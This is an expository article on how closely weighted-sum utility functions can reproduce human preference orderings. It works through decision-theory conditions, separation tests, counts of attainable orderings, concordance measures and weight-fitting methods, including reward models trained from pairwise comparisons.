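# How well linear utility functions approximate human preference orderings

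## Preferences over options with several attributes

A linear utility function scores an option by multiplying each of its measured properties by a weight and adding the products. For example, someone looking for a flat might award two points per square metre and subtract three per minute of commuting. Economists, decision analysts and AI researchers fit such functions to people's choices because a short list of weights is easy to read and compute with, while the preferences behind the choices are mostly unwritten. A person may rank options by some other rule, however, in which case the weighted sum is an approximation. Its quality depends on how often it ranks two options in the same order as the person would.

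### Preference orderings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, such as rating X above Y. One such judgment about two options is a comparison. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four options and forty-five for ten. If the comparisons are consistent, they rank the options from best to worst, and this ranking is the person's preference ordering.

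The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions for coherent preferences. Completeness means that, of any two options, the person rates at least one at least as highly as the other. Transitivity means that someone who rates B at least as highly as A, and C at least as highly as B, also rates C at least as highly as A. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires either condition. Many sensible people, for example, have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty. But if both conditions hold and the set of options is finite, there is a utility function that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options.

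These numbers represent only the order of the options. If 1, 2, 4 and 10 represent someone's ranking of four options, then 3, 20, 21 and 500 represent it equally well, because the sizes of the gaps have no meaning. Saying that a person "has a utility function" is therefore a fairly weak claim, and it is much stronger to claim that some weighted sum of the options' properties can serve as that function.

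### Attributes and weights

The properties that go into the sum are the option's attributes. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the measurement of preferences, Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant who must choose among five offices. The attributes are the commute in minutes, the percentage of clients living nearby, the level of services (graded A, B or C), the floor area and the monthly cost. The consultant can eliminate one office immediately because another has the same area and is better on every other attribute. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Dominance settles few choices. To choose among the remaining offices, the consultant has to decide how much of one attribute makes up for a loss on another, and weights are a way of recording these decisions.

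With $d$ attributes, a linear utility is

$$u(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d,$$

where $x_1$ is the option's level on the first attribute and $w_1$ the weight on that attribute. Attributes of which people want less, such as cost, take a negative weight, or the analyst flips the scale. Letter grades need numbers before they can enter the sum at all. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, and it depends on the units: measure the commute in hours instead of minutes and its weight must grow sixtyfold to keep the same ranking. A large weight is therefore no sign, by itself, that an attribute matters a great deal.

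Only the ratios count. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, write a comparison as the sign of a single quantity. A person with weights $w$ prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$w_1(x_1-y_1) + \dots + w_d(x_d-y_d) > 0.$$

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes the size of the difference between two options' scores but not its sign, so every comparison comes out the same. One can therefore scale the weights to add up to one. With two attributes, that leaves only one weight to choose.

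The table compares two rankings of four options, each scored on two attributes where more is better. One is the ranking of a hypothetical person who judges each option by its weaker attribute, as a traveller might judge a route by its worst leg. The other comes from a weighted sum that gives each attribute a weight of 0.5.

| Option | Attributes | Weaker attribute | Person's rank | Weighted sum | Rank by weighted sum |
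|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2) | 2 | 3 | 5.5 | 2 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | (1, 9) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| D | (10, 10) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The person ranks the options D, B, A, C, and the weighted sum ranks them D, A, C, B. D dominates the other three, so any positive weights put it first. The two orders differ only in the position of B. In the sum, A's 9 makes up for its 2, but for this person nothing makes up for a 2. Weights of 1 and 1 double every score and don't change the order. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 change it to D, C, A, B, which still puts B last. Some orderings cannot be reproduced by any weighted sum.

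### Three meanings of "linear"

People who call a utility function linear may mean that it is linear in the attributes, additive, or linear in probabilities. The question of how well linear utilities match human orderings is about linearity in the attributes, but people often use arguments for one kind of linearity to support another, so it helps to distinguish them.

If utility is linear in the attributes, an extra unit of an attribute is worth the same however much of it there already is. A consultant in an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot violates this. From an office with 70% of clients nearby, the consultant accepts a commute five minutes longer in return for 8 more percentage points of clients. From 78%, the consultant requires 10 more points for the same five-minute increase. No fixed pair of weights on minutes and percentage points fits both trade-offs.

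An additive utility can give both, because each attribute first passes through a curve of its own:

$$v(x) = \lambda_1 v_1(x_1) + \dots + \lambda_n v_n(x_n).$$

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, call the additive value function $\sum_i \lambda_i v_i(x_i)$ the most common approach to options with several attributes. Each curve $v_i$ runs from 0 at the worst level of attribute $i$ to 1 at the best, and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Smith and Dyer describe how Parnell and colleagues (1998) used this form to evaluate 43 proposed systems for the US Air Force on 134 attributes. With three or more attributes, such a function exists when a person's tradeoffs within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others, a condition called mutual preferential independence. A linear utility function requires this condition and also requires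 every $v_i$ to be a straight line.

The curves make a real difference. Score each attribute in the table as $-1/x$, which rises steeply at low levels and flattens out at high ones, and add the two results. D gets −0.20, B −0.50, A −0.61 and C −1.11, which is the person's own order. (The match holds for these four options. For a pair such as (2, 100) and (3, 3) the sum and the person part ways again, and one would need a steeper curve.)

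A rule that multiplies attributes can give the same ranking as one that adds them. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a term for consumption. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with the same ranking. A weighted sum of those logarithms is linear in its features, the numbers that the model weights, though not in the raw attributes. Smith and Dyer warn that it is easy to choose the wrong curves, because an analyst who asks about each attribute separately will tend to recover plain quality and the square root of years, and then add them. For example, hold consumption fixed and let quality run from 0.2 to 1 and length from 0 to 50 years. If both curves are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and weighted equally, their sum ranks 49 years at quality 0.2 above nine years at quality 0.6. The person's own rule ranks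 the shorter life higher, with a score of 1.8 against 1.4.

Linearity in probabilities belongs to expected utility theory, which deals with gambles. The expected utility of a gamble $L$ is

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\,u(O_k),$$

the utility of each outcome $O_k$ times its probability $p_k$, summed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity and two more about how preferences respond to changes in the odds) ranks gambles as if by this formula. The theorem puts no restriction on how $u$ depends on an outcome's attributes.

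Suppose the person's weaker-attribute scores in the table also measure how much each option is worth in a gamble. A fair coin toss between A and C is then worth 1.5, the average of 2 and 1, while a sure option with the average of their attributes, (5, 5.5), is worth 5. With a linear utility and equal weights, both would be worth 5.25. So a person can obey every axiom of expected utility while ranking sure options by a rule very different from a weighted sum, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not justify adding up attributes.

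### From comparisons to reward models

Comparisons are also the raw material for training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these picks, that is, a model that gives any answer a single score, and train the AI system towards answers that score well. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the usual training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r_i$ and $r_j$:

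$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and an answer that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Multiplying all the scores by ten would keep the ranking of the answers but push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the size of the scores matters here as well as their order.

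The formula does not specify how an option's score depends on its attributes, which is set by the form of the utility function. Suppose the person in the table picks B over A. If each option's score is its weaker attribute, the probability of that pick is 88%. With the equal-weight sum, A leads by 1.5 and the probability falls to 18%. Training would respond by moving weight to the second attribute, where B is ahead of A. But C is higher still on that attribute, so the change makes the person's preference for B over C harder to fit. Collecting more picks from the same person does not help, because the error comes from the function's linear form. Developers of language models seldom work with a fixed list of attributes. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a small linear layer on top of a language model weights the network's internal representation of the answer, so the score is linear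 in features that the network has learned. That loosens the restriction a great deal, but the Bradley-Terry model still assumes that one score per answer can explain all the choice probabilities, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that real comparison data may not have that structure.

### The dispute over adding up values

The practical case for weighted sums is strong. Anyone can read the weights and object to one of them, and learning the weights takes few questions. In a study of what a heart-transplant system should aim for, Zilberstein and colleagues learned linear utilities from about forty questions per participant. They call linear utilities the canonical representation of preferences over several attributes. They also prove that if people's utilities may take any form in which more is never worse, finding the best outcome for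 just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. When they gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, none of the resulting predictors was more accurate than the weighted sums. In the United States, the system that allocates donor lungs already ranks patients by a weighted score.

Some writers object that this whole procedure misdescribes human values. They observe that philosophers repeatedly divide value into parts and add them up: happiness over the moments of a life, welfare over people, worth over the possible results of a gamble, and one person's separate concerns, each with its weight. In their view, people's values don't divide this way, and many paradoxes about value arise from dividing them. A common reply is that two of these sums rest on theorems, von Neumann and Morgenstern's for gambles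 and the economist John Harsanyi's for adding across people. But neither theorem covers the weighting of one person's separate concerns, which is the case that matters here and which requires strong assumptions of independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences acknowledges. The person in the table follows strict maximin, the principle of judging an option by its worst aspect. Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), who worry about conflicts among the values of a single human, sought an alternative to a plain sum and built scoring functions for AI agents on a softened form of maximin.

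Defenders of additive models also blame failures on poorly chosen attributes. A diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates the independence condition if the attributes are "main course" and "wine", but the problem may disappear if we add an attribute for how well the two go together. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors explain nearly all such failures this way. This is a fair point about how to build a good model, but an analyst who can change the attributes until a sum fits learns little about how well sums fit the original attributes.

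Once the attributes are fixed, much of the disagreement is about how many pairs of options a weighted sum orders correctly. It can order most pairs correctly even if its critics are right about how a person thinks. In the table, equal weights agree with the person on four of the six comparisons. In three of those four, D is better on both attributes, so any positive weights would give the right order.

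## Which preference orderings a weighted sum can reproduce

A weighted sum reproduces a person's preference for option $x$ over option $y$ when its weights $w$ satisfy $w\cdot(x-y)>0$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Each such preference rules out half of all possible weight vectors. A weighted sum can reproduce a whole preference ordering if at least one weight vector satisfies the inequality for every comparison.

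The person who judges options by their weaker attribute ranks D (10, 10) first, then B (4, 4), A (9, 2) and C (1, 9). Neighbours in this ranking give three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} D-B&=(6,6): & 6w_1+6w_2&>0\\ B-A&=(-5,2): & -5w_1+2w_2&>0\\ A-C&=(8,-7): & 8w_1-7w_2&>0 \end{aligned}$$

Only neighbours in the ordering need to be compared, because every other difference is a sum of the differences between neighbours. For instance, adding the last two gives $B-C=(3,-5)$, so the weights must also satisfy $3w_1-5w_2>0$. Any positive weights put D above B. But no non-negative weights put B above both A and C, because the second weight would have to be more than 2.5 times the first to put B above A, and less than 0.6 times the first to put B above C.

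The average of A and C is (5, 5.5), which is higher than B on both attributes. A weighted sum scores the average of two options at the average of their scores. With non-negative weights, that average is at least B's score, so A or C must score at least as high as B, even though neither dominates B. If D were unavailable, the person would choose B, but no non-negative weights would make B the sole winner.

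### An exact test

*Inequalities and alternatives* (Border, 2020), a set of lecture notes, gives a general version of this argument, which Paul Gordan published in 1873. For any finite list of differences, exactly one of two things is true. Either some weights have a positive product with every difference, or one can multiply the differences by non-negative numbers, not all zero, so that they add up to the zero vector.

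The weights and the combination can't both exist. If the weights had a positive product with every difference, they would also have a positive product with the combination, but the combination is the zero vector, so that product is zero. For the other half of the theorem, suppose no such combination exists. Then the weighted average of the differences nearest to the origin is not the origin itself, and its coordinates can serve as the weights. If some difference had a zero or negative product with it, moving a little towards that difference would give a weighted average even closer to the origin.

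When the weights may not be negative, the test changes slightly. Suitable weights exist unless some combination of the differences, with non-negative multipliers that are not all zero, is zero or less on every attribute. Border gives this version under Jean Ville's name. In the example, $(B-A)+(B-C)=(-2,-3)$, so no suitable weights exist.

An analyst who doesn't know whether people like an attribute may want to allow negative weights. That would help if the person had only compared B with A and C, since weights of −1 and −1 put B first of the three. But those weights put D last. In fact no weights of any sign reproduce the full ranking, because

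$$19(D-B)+48(B-A)+42(B-C)=(0,0).$$

These multipliers come from the point where the line from A to C crosses the line from B to D, at about (5.27, 5.27). Mixing 48 parts of A with 42 parts of C gives that point, and so does mixing 71 parts of B with 19 parts of D. The person prefers both B and D to both A and C, so a linear utility that reproduced these preferences would have to score the second mixture higher than the first, even though they are the same point.

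The test also detects contradictory preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three differences add up to zero whatever the attributes are, and no utility function fits. When there are many comparisons, a linear programming solver can run the test, finding either the weights or the multipliers. The result is only yes or no, so a ranking with a single misplaced pair fails just as one that is far from linear does. To measure the distance from linearity, one could instead calculate how much extra score each option would need for the conditions to hold.

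### Counting the attainable orderings

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, imagined an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their numerical attributes, and counted the rankings the judge could produce. With two attributes, the possible weights can be represented as a circle, because only the direction of the weight vector affects the ranking. Each pair of options ties at exactly two opposite points on the circle, and the ranking stays the same between neighbouring ties. Since $m$ options form $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, there are $m(m-1)$ ties and therefore $m(m-1)$ orderings.

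That makes 12 of the 24 possible orderings for four options. For ten options it makes 90 of 3,628,800, or one in 40,320. These figures allow negative weights. If the weights must be positive, the example has only four attainable orderings:

| Weight on the first attribute, out of 1 | Order |
|---|---|
| Above 0.625 | D, A, B, C |
| 0.467 to 0.625 | D, A, C, B |
| 0.286 to 0.467 | D, C, A, B |
| Below 0.286 | D, C, B, A |

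Of the six orderings that put D first, only the two that put B second are missing from the table. In general, with two attributes and positive weights, each pair of options in which neither dominates the other adds one ordering, so ten options with no dominance among them (45 pairs) allow 46 orderings.

The count of $m(m-1)$ assumes that no two pairs tie at the same weights. Cover's requirement that the points be in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line, doesn't guarantee this. The corners of a square meet that requirement, but opposite sides are parallel, so there are only four distinct slopes and eight orderings. *Ordering points by linear functionals* (Edelman, 2002) treats the two-attribute case as a problem of counting slopes. The six slopes between A, B, C and D all differ, so the count of 12 holds. Coarse attributes such as star ratings often produce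 equal slopes, so they allow fewer orderings than the formula gives.

More attributes allow more orderings. Write $Q(m,d)$ for the number with $m$ options and $d$ attributes. Cover proved that

$$Q(m+1,d)=Q(m,d)+m\,Q(m,d-1).$$

A new option creates $m$ new pairs, and each of them cuts $Q(m,d-1)$ of the existing regions of weights in two. Starting from two orderings for two options, or for any number of options with one attribute, the rule gives these counts for ten options:

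| Attributes | Attainable orderings | Share of all 3,628,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 0.002% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 18,990 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 557,640 | 15% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Cover also found that the share equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ tails in $m-2$ coin flips, where the coins land heads with probabilities 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to $1/m$. For a hundred options, the expected number of heads in the 98 flips is less than four, so a weighted sum needs about 95 attributes to match half of all orderings.

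People's rankings aren't drawn at random from all orderings, since most people put D first. The orderings a weighted sum can produce also depend on where the options lie. Cover points out that no weights can rank a point first or last if it lies inside the triangle formed by three others. A weighted sum can't reproduce the person's ranking when B is (4, 4), but it can if B moves to (6, 6), inside the triangle of A, C and D. The person's rule still ranks the options D, B, A, C, and equal weights give the same order, with totals of 20, 12, 11 and 10.

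As in the last row of the table, a weighted sum can reproduce every ordering of $m$ options when there are at least $m-1$ attributes, the weights can be positive or negative, and the points are in general position. A ranking imposes $m-1$ conditions, one for each pair of neighbours, and with that many weights each condition can be satisfied separately. Suppose B is back at (4, 4) and is the only one of the four flats with a blue door. A third attribute is 1 for a blue door and 0 otherwise, and it has a weight of 4, while the first two attributes each have a weight of 1. B's score rises from 8 to 12 and the order becomes D, B, A, C, even though the person doesn't care about doors. A perfect fit to a few options with many attributes is therefore no evidence that anyone's preferences are linear.

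### What additive utilities require

The failure in the original example comes from the features, since the additive utility $-1/x_1-1/x_2$ reproduces the person's order. The transformation puts A at (−0.11, −0.50), B at (−0.25, −0.25) and C at (−1.00, −0.11). The average of A and C is then about (−0.56, −0.31), which is worse than B on both features, so the separation test no longer rules out a weighted sum.

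If a person ranks options by their weaker attribute and all attribute levels are positive, steeper curves can reproduce any finite list of the person's strict preferences. The utility $-1/x_1^k-1/x_2^k$ agrees with all of them once $k$ is large enough, because the weaker attribute then largely determines the sum. No additive utility with increasing curves can reproduce the person's indifference between (2, 2) and (2, 100), since it must give the second option a higher score.

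Gordan's test can also be used to find which preferences an additive utility can represent. Each level of each attribute becomes its own yes-or-no feature, such as "scores 9 on the first attribute". An additive utility is a weighted sum of these features, because each curve assigns a number to each level. Preferences fail the test exactly when there is a list of strict comparisons, with repeats allowed, in which each level appears equally often among the preferred options and the rejected ones. *Notes on Separability of Preferences* (2026) calls the absence of any such list the cancellation condition. A, B, C and D share no levels, so every ranking of them, even one that puts D last, passes if the curves may take any shape. An analyst therefore needs options that share levels to learn whether preferences are additive.

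Checking every possible list is tedious. The economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964, showed that a few simple conditions are enough when attributes vary continuously and people can compare all combinations of levels. One is preferential independence. With two attributes, it requires that someone who prefers a larger flat to a smaller one at one commuting time also prefers it at every other commuting time. Mutual preferential independence is enough for three or more attributes, but with two one also needs double cancellation:

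$$(a,p)\succ(b,q)\ \text{ and }\ (b,r)\succ(c,p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad(a,r)\succ(c,q).$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are levels of the first attribute, and $p$, $q$ and $r$ are levels of the second. An additive utility turns the two preferences on the left into inequalities. When we add them, the values of $b$ and $p$ cancel and the preference on the right remains.

A preference ordering can satisfy independence but violate double cancellation, in which case no weighted sum can reproduce it. *Notes on Separability of Preferences* includes an example in which a person scores options by $xy+x^y$, with $x$ equal to 1, 2 or 3 and $y$ equal to 1, 3 or 5. More of either attribute is always better, so independence holds. The options (2, 1) and (1, 3) tie at 4, and (1, 5) and (3, 1) tie at 6. If the utility were additive, adding these two equalities would show that (2, 5) and (3, 3) also tie, but they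 score 42 and 36.

Yes-or-no attributes have a result of their own. A curve over two levels is always a straight line, so additive and linear utilities are the same thing. The notes credit Bradley, Hodge and Kilgour (2005) with the finding that independence guarantees such a utility for up to four of these attributes. It no longer does for five. Suppose a hotel sells five extras, and a guest prefers

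- extras 2, 3 and 5 to extras 1 and 4
- extras 1 and 5 to extras 2 and 3
- extras 3 and 4 to extras 2 and 5
- extra 2 to extras 3 and 5.

None of these four choices looks odd, and an ordering that satisfies independence can include them all. But each extra appears as often in the preferred bundles as in the rejected ones, so no set of weights can reproduce all four choices.

For attributes with more levels, linearity is a stronger condition than additivity. A linear utility ranks two options only by the difference between them, so adding the same amount to both must never reverse a preference. The person in the example prefers B (4, 4) to A (9, 2). Adding 10 to the second attribute of each makes the choice (4, 14) or (9, 12), and the person now prefers the second option, whose weaker attribute is 9. The additive utility $-1/x_1-1/x_2$ reverses its ranking in the same way, but no weighted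 sum of the raw attributes can. An analyst can therefore check for linearity with two questions, though a person whose preference holds for one pair may still reverse it for another.

### Finding features that make a utility linear

Replacing a feature's raw value with a curved function of it can let a weighted sum reproduce orderings it otherwise could not. In 2004 the computer scientist Jon Doyle asked whether one can always find new dimensions for describing options that make the utility function linear, and whether those dimensions can mean something to people.

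A weighted sum can trivially reproduce a person's preference ordering if its only feature is the person's own utility, with a weight of 1. In the example, that feature is the smaller of the two attributes, which is easy to understand. But the analyst has to know how the person judges options before writing the feature down, and the purpose of fitting a model was to find that out.

Sometimes a modest addition is enough. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, consider voters who rank candidates by how near they are to the voter's own position $p$ on two issues. The squared distance from a candidate $x$ is

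$$|x-p|^2=|x|^2-2\,p\cdot x+|p|^2,$$

and the last term is the same for every candidate. Nearness is therefore a weighted sum of three features: the two positions and $|x|^2$. The voter's own position appears only in the weights, so the same three features serve every voter. By the formula that Carbonero and colleagues use, nearest-first voting allows at most 18 orderings of four candidates and 916 of ten, against 12 and 90 for a weighted sum of the two positions.

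Each added feature increases the data a model needs, because it takes more answers to pick one ordering from a larger set. Picking out one of 90 orderings takes at least seven yes-or-no answers, since six answers can distinguish only 64 cases. With a third feature and free weights, the model can produce up to 1,742 orderings of ten options, and the minimum rises to 11 answers. For an unrestricted ranking of ten options, the minimum is 22 answers.

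Domshlak and Joachims (2012), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, credit Shoham (1997), in *A Symmetric View of Utilities and Probabilities*, with showing that every utility function can be written as a weighted sum of some set of features, though there may be exponentially more features than original attributes. They object that Shoham's features generally have no natural connection to those attributes, so it's unclear how to ask anyone about them. They instead propose a feature for every combination of attribute values. For a car buyer who wants an automatic gearbox only in a minivan, "minivan and automatic" gets its own weight, separate from the weights for "minivan" and "automatic".

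Domshlak and Joachims prove that with $n$ yes-or-no attributes, any preference ordering is linear in $4^n$ features built from combinations of attribute values, of which only $3^n-1$ can affect the ordering. Some of these features describe one option completely, so one can give each option whatever score its rank requires and set all other weights to zero, which makes the utility function a lookup table. Ten attributes give 1,024 possible options and 59,048 features that can affect the ordering, and singling out one ranking of all the options takes more than 8,700 yes-or-no answers. For rankings produced by weighted sums of the ten attributes themselves, the same counting argument gives a minimum below 120.

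Nobody could answer that many questions, so the method has to infer most of the ranking. Domshlak and Joachims choose the smallest weights that satisfy every preference the person has stated, favouring features that combine few attributes. The kernel method, a standard machine-learning technique, lets them do this without listing the features. They tested their method on film ratings from 45 users, describing each film by its decade, its genres and whether it was still in cinemas. A program first extracted general rules from each user's ratings, such as a preference for 1980s thrillers over non-classic horror films, and their method then turned these rules into a utility function.

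With few rules, the number of attributes a feature could combine made little difference. With more rules, features that combined many attributes did substantially better, and the resulting utility functions misordered about 27% of film pairs that the user had rated differently, compared with 50% for random ordering. The extracted rules, which need not form a consistent ranking, were wrong on 24%, so most of the remaining error came from the rules and the coarse descriptions of the films. Direct comparisons between individual films gave worse results than general rules. The method can therefore turn rules into a fairly faithful ranking, but these rules were extracted from users' ratings rather than stated by the users. Domshlak and Joachims did not determine how many statements a person would have to make for the inferred ranking to come close enough to their own.

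## Measuring fit by concordance

Unlike the exact test, a count of correctly ordered comparisons shows how far a ranking is from linear. The concordance of a utility function with a person is the share of the person's comparisons that it orders as the person does. If the person preferred $x_k$ to $y_k$ in comparison $k$, out of $n$ comparisons, a linear utility with weights $w$ has concordance

$$C(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{w\cdot(x_k-y_k)>0\},$$

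where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Tied scores usually earn half a point. Guessing by coin flip gives 0.5 on average. The best linear concordance is the highest value that any permitted weights reach.

For the person who judges options by their weaker attribute, and so ranks D, B, A, C, the four orderings that positive weights allow do this well:

| Weight on the first attribute, out of 1 | Order | Correct among A, B and C | Correct among all four |
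|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.625 | D, A, B, C | 2 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.467 to 0.625 | D, A, C, B | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 0.286 to 0.467 | D, C, A, B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Below 0.286 | D, C, B, A | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

With non-negative weights, the best linear concordance is therefore 2/3 over A, B and C, and 5/6 over all four options. The second figure is higher only because it includes the three pairs in which D dominates the other option, which even positive weights drawn at random would order correctly.

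### Related measures, and two that only sound related

Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total. Without ties this is $C-(1-C)$, so

$$\tau = 2C-1.$$

A concordance of 5/6 corresponds to a tau of 2/3. The number of wrongly ordered pairs equals the fewest swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. Here one swap, of A and B, is enough.

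The conversion from tau to concordance fails when many pairs are tied. In *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016) learned utilities from simulated users' answers and scored them by tau on 10,000 new options. Their model multiplies curves together, so it isn't linear. For a user with the utility $f_1+10f_2$, their best method reached a tau of 0.96, which is a concordance of 0.98. Another user wanted $f_1$ as low as possible, provided that $f_2$ was above 0.6 and $f_3$ below 0.2, and saw no difference between options that broke either limit. The best tau for that user was 0.33. If the options are spread evenly, 92% of them break at least one limit, so about 85% of all pairs are ties. If those pairs count as ties in the scoring, the usual tie-adjusted tau can't exceed 0.39 however good the model is, and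 0.33 would mean that the model ordered about 92% of the remaining pairs correctly.

Medical statisticians use concordance to judge models that predict which patients will die or relapse first. Their measure is the concordance index, or C-index, which Frank Harrell and colleagues introduced in 1982. It leaves out pairs whose true order is unknown, for instance because one patient left the study early. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025) found in *The C-index Multiverse* that software packages can produce different C-index values for the same model, partly because some give half credit for tied predictions and others give none. A model that assigns every patient the same score gets 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

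In AI, a reward model's accuracy is also concordance, the share of human comparisons in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. These comparisons seldom form a single ranking, because people usually compare answers to the same prompt, and different people judge answers to different prompts.

Two other measures have similar names. Kendall's W, the "coefficient of concordance", measures how far several judges agree with one another. It is 1 if they all give the same ranking, so a panel who all judge each option by its weaker attribute would have a W of 1 even though no weighted sum reproduces their ranking. The concordance index in ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that Bernard Roy began in the 1960s, compares two options rather than a model and a person. It is the share of the total weight on attributes where one option is at least as good as the other. With equal weights,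 A has an index of 0.5 against B, because A is better on one of the two attributes.

### Searching for the best weights

With two attributes, the search is easy, because one can try a single set of weights between each pair of neighbouring ties, as in the table. With many attributes, there are far too many regions to try, and the count does not indicate where to look next, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and otherwise makes it jump.

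Economists have studied this problem since 1975, when Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator. For yes-or-no outcomes $Y_i$ with attributes $X_i$, it chooses the weights $b$ that maximise

$$\sum_i \left(Y_i-\tfrac12\right)\mathbf 1\{b\cdot X_i>0\}.$$

Let $X_i$ be the difference between two options and $Y_i$ be 1 if the person picked the first. The sum then rises by a fixed amount for each additional comparison that the weights predict correctly, so maximum score and best linear concordance give the same weights. The method's only assumption about people's mistakes is that the person picks the option with the higher score more than half the time. The error rate may otherwise vary in any way from pair to pair.

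Horowitz and Lee (2025), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, point out that the maximisation is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They put the practical limit of exact solvers at around a thousand observations. The estimate also improves slowly as the sample grows. Its typical error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for a logistic fit of a correct model.

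Several sets of weights may also tie for the best count but disagree about new cases. In the example, all weights above 0.625 fit equally well, but a weight of 0.7 ranks (6, 5) above (7, 2), and a weight of 0.8 reverses that order. Horowitz and Lee suggest finding the lowest and highest score differences between the two options across the tied weights. If one is negative and the other positive, they suggest leaving the case undecided or choosing at random. If some set of weights fits the majority answer on every question, two linear programs can find these limits without a hard search.

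Aaron Han's maximum rank correlation estimator (1987) uses an outcome for each option, such as a star rating, rather than comparisons between options. It picks the weights that put the most pairs of options in the order of their outcomes, which in effect maximises Kendall's tau. Because each option appears in many pairs, the estimate's error shrinks faster than Manski's, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of options.

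Finding the weights that order the most pairs correctly is still hard. Shin and Todorov (2020), in *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, gave each pair a variable that is 1 if the weights order it correctly and 0 otherwise, then used a solver that can rule out whole groups of combinations at once. They tested it on 100 women, 55 of whom had jobs, looking for weights on seven characteristics that would rank the women with jobs above the others. In ten minutes the solver found weights that correctly ordered 85.6% of the pairs in which one woman had a job and the other didn't. A standard local search that started from an ordinary regression reached 83.5%, and ten minutes of restarts from random points reached 81%. The difference in concordance is small, but the local search gave a positive weight to having older children, while the solver gave a negative one.

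### Logistic fits as a substitute

Most analysts avoid the search and fit a Bradley-Terry model instead. With a linear utility, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{k}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-w\cdot(x_k-y_k)}\right).$$

The sum of logistic penalties is smooth and has no false minima, so a computer can fit thousands of weights to millions of comparisons. But it treats errors differently from concordance, which counts each wrong pair as one error. The logistic penalty for a wrong pair grows roughly in proportion to the score gap, and even a correct pair gets a small penalty if the gap is small.

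In the example this makes no difference. A Bradley-Terry fit to the six comparisons puts 0.69 of the weight on the first attribute, ranks the options D, A, B, C and gets five comparisons right, the best possible. If A changes to (19, 2) and D to (20, 10), their weaker attributes stay the same, so the person's ranking does too, and weights above 0.625 on the first attribute still get five right. But the Bradley-Terry fit lowers that weight to 0.48 and gets only four right. A is now 15 points ahead of B on the first attribute, so the fit is heavily penalized for ranking A above B. Lowering the weight on the first attribute reduces that penalty but puts B and C in the wrong order.

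If a linear Bradley-Terry model is the true one, maximizing concordance and fitting a logistic model find the same weights given enough data. If some weights order every comparison correctly, a logistic fit will also find weights that do. The two methods find different weights when the linear form is wrong, or when people mistakenly choose an option with much lower utility.

Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, worked out how much worse the logistic fit can be than the best linear rule. They cite an earlier result that, on data built to be difficult, the logistic fit can be wrong almost everywhere that rule is right. On better-behaved data, where the points are spread out in all directions and extreme values are rare, the logistic fit's error rate can still shrink as slowly as the square root of the best rule's, so cutting the best possible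 error a hundredfold may cut the logistic error only tenfold. Their example of this slow rate has a small cluster of points on the wrong side and a density that jumps abruptly from one direction to another. If the density changes smoothly with direction, the logistic error stays roughly proportional to the best possible error. Without smoothness, they get nearly the same guarantee by adding an easy second fitting step, which starts from the logistic weights and uses a penalty that is zero for correctly ordered pairs.

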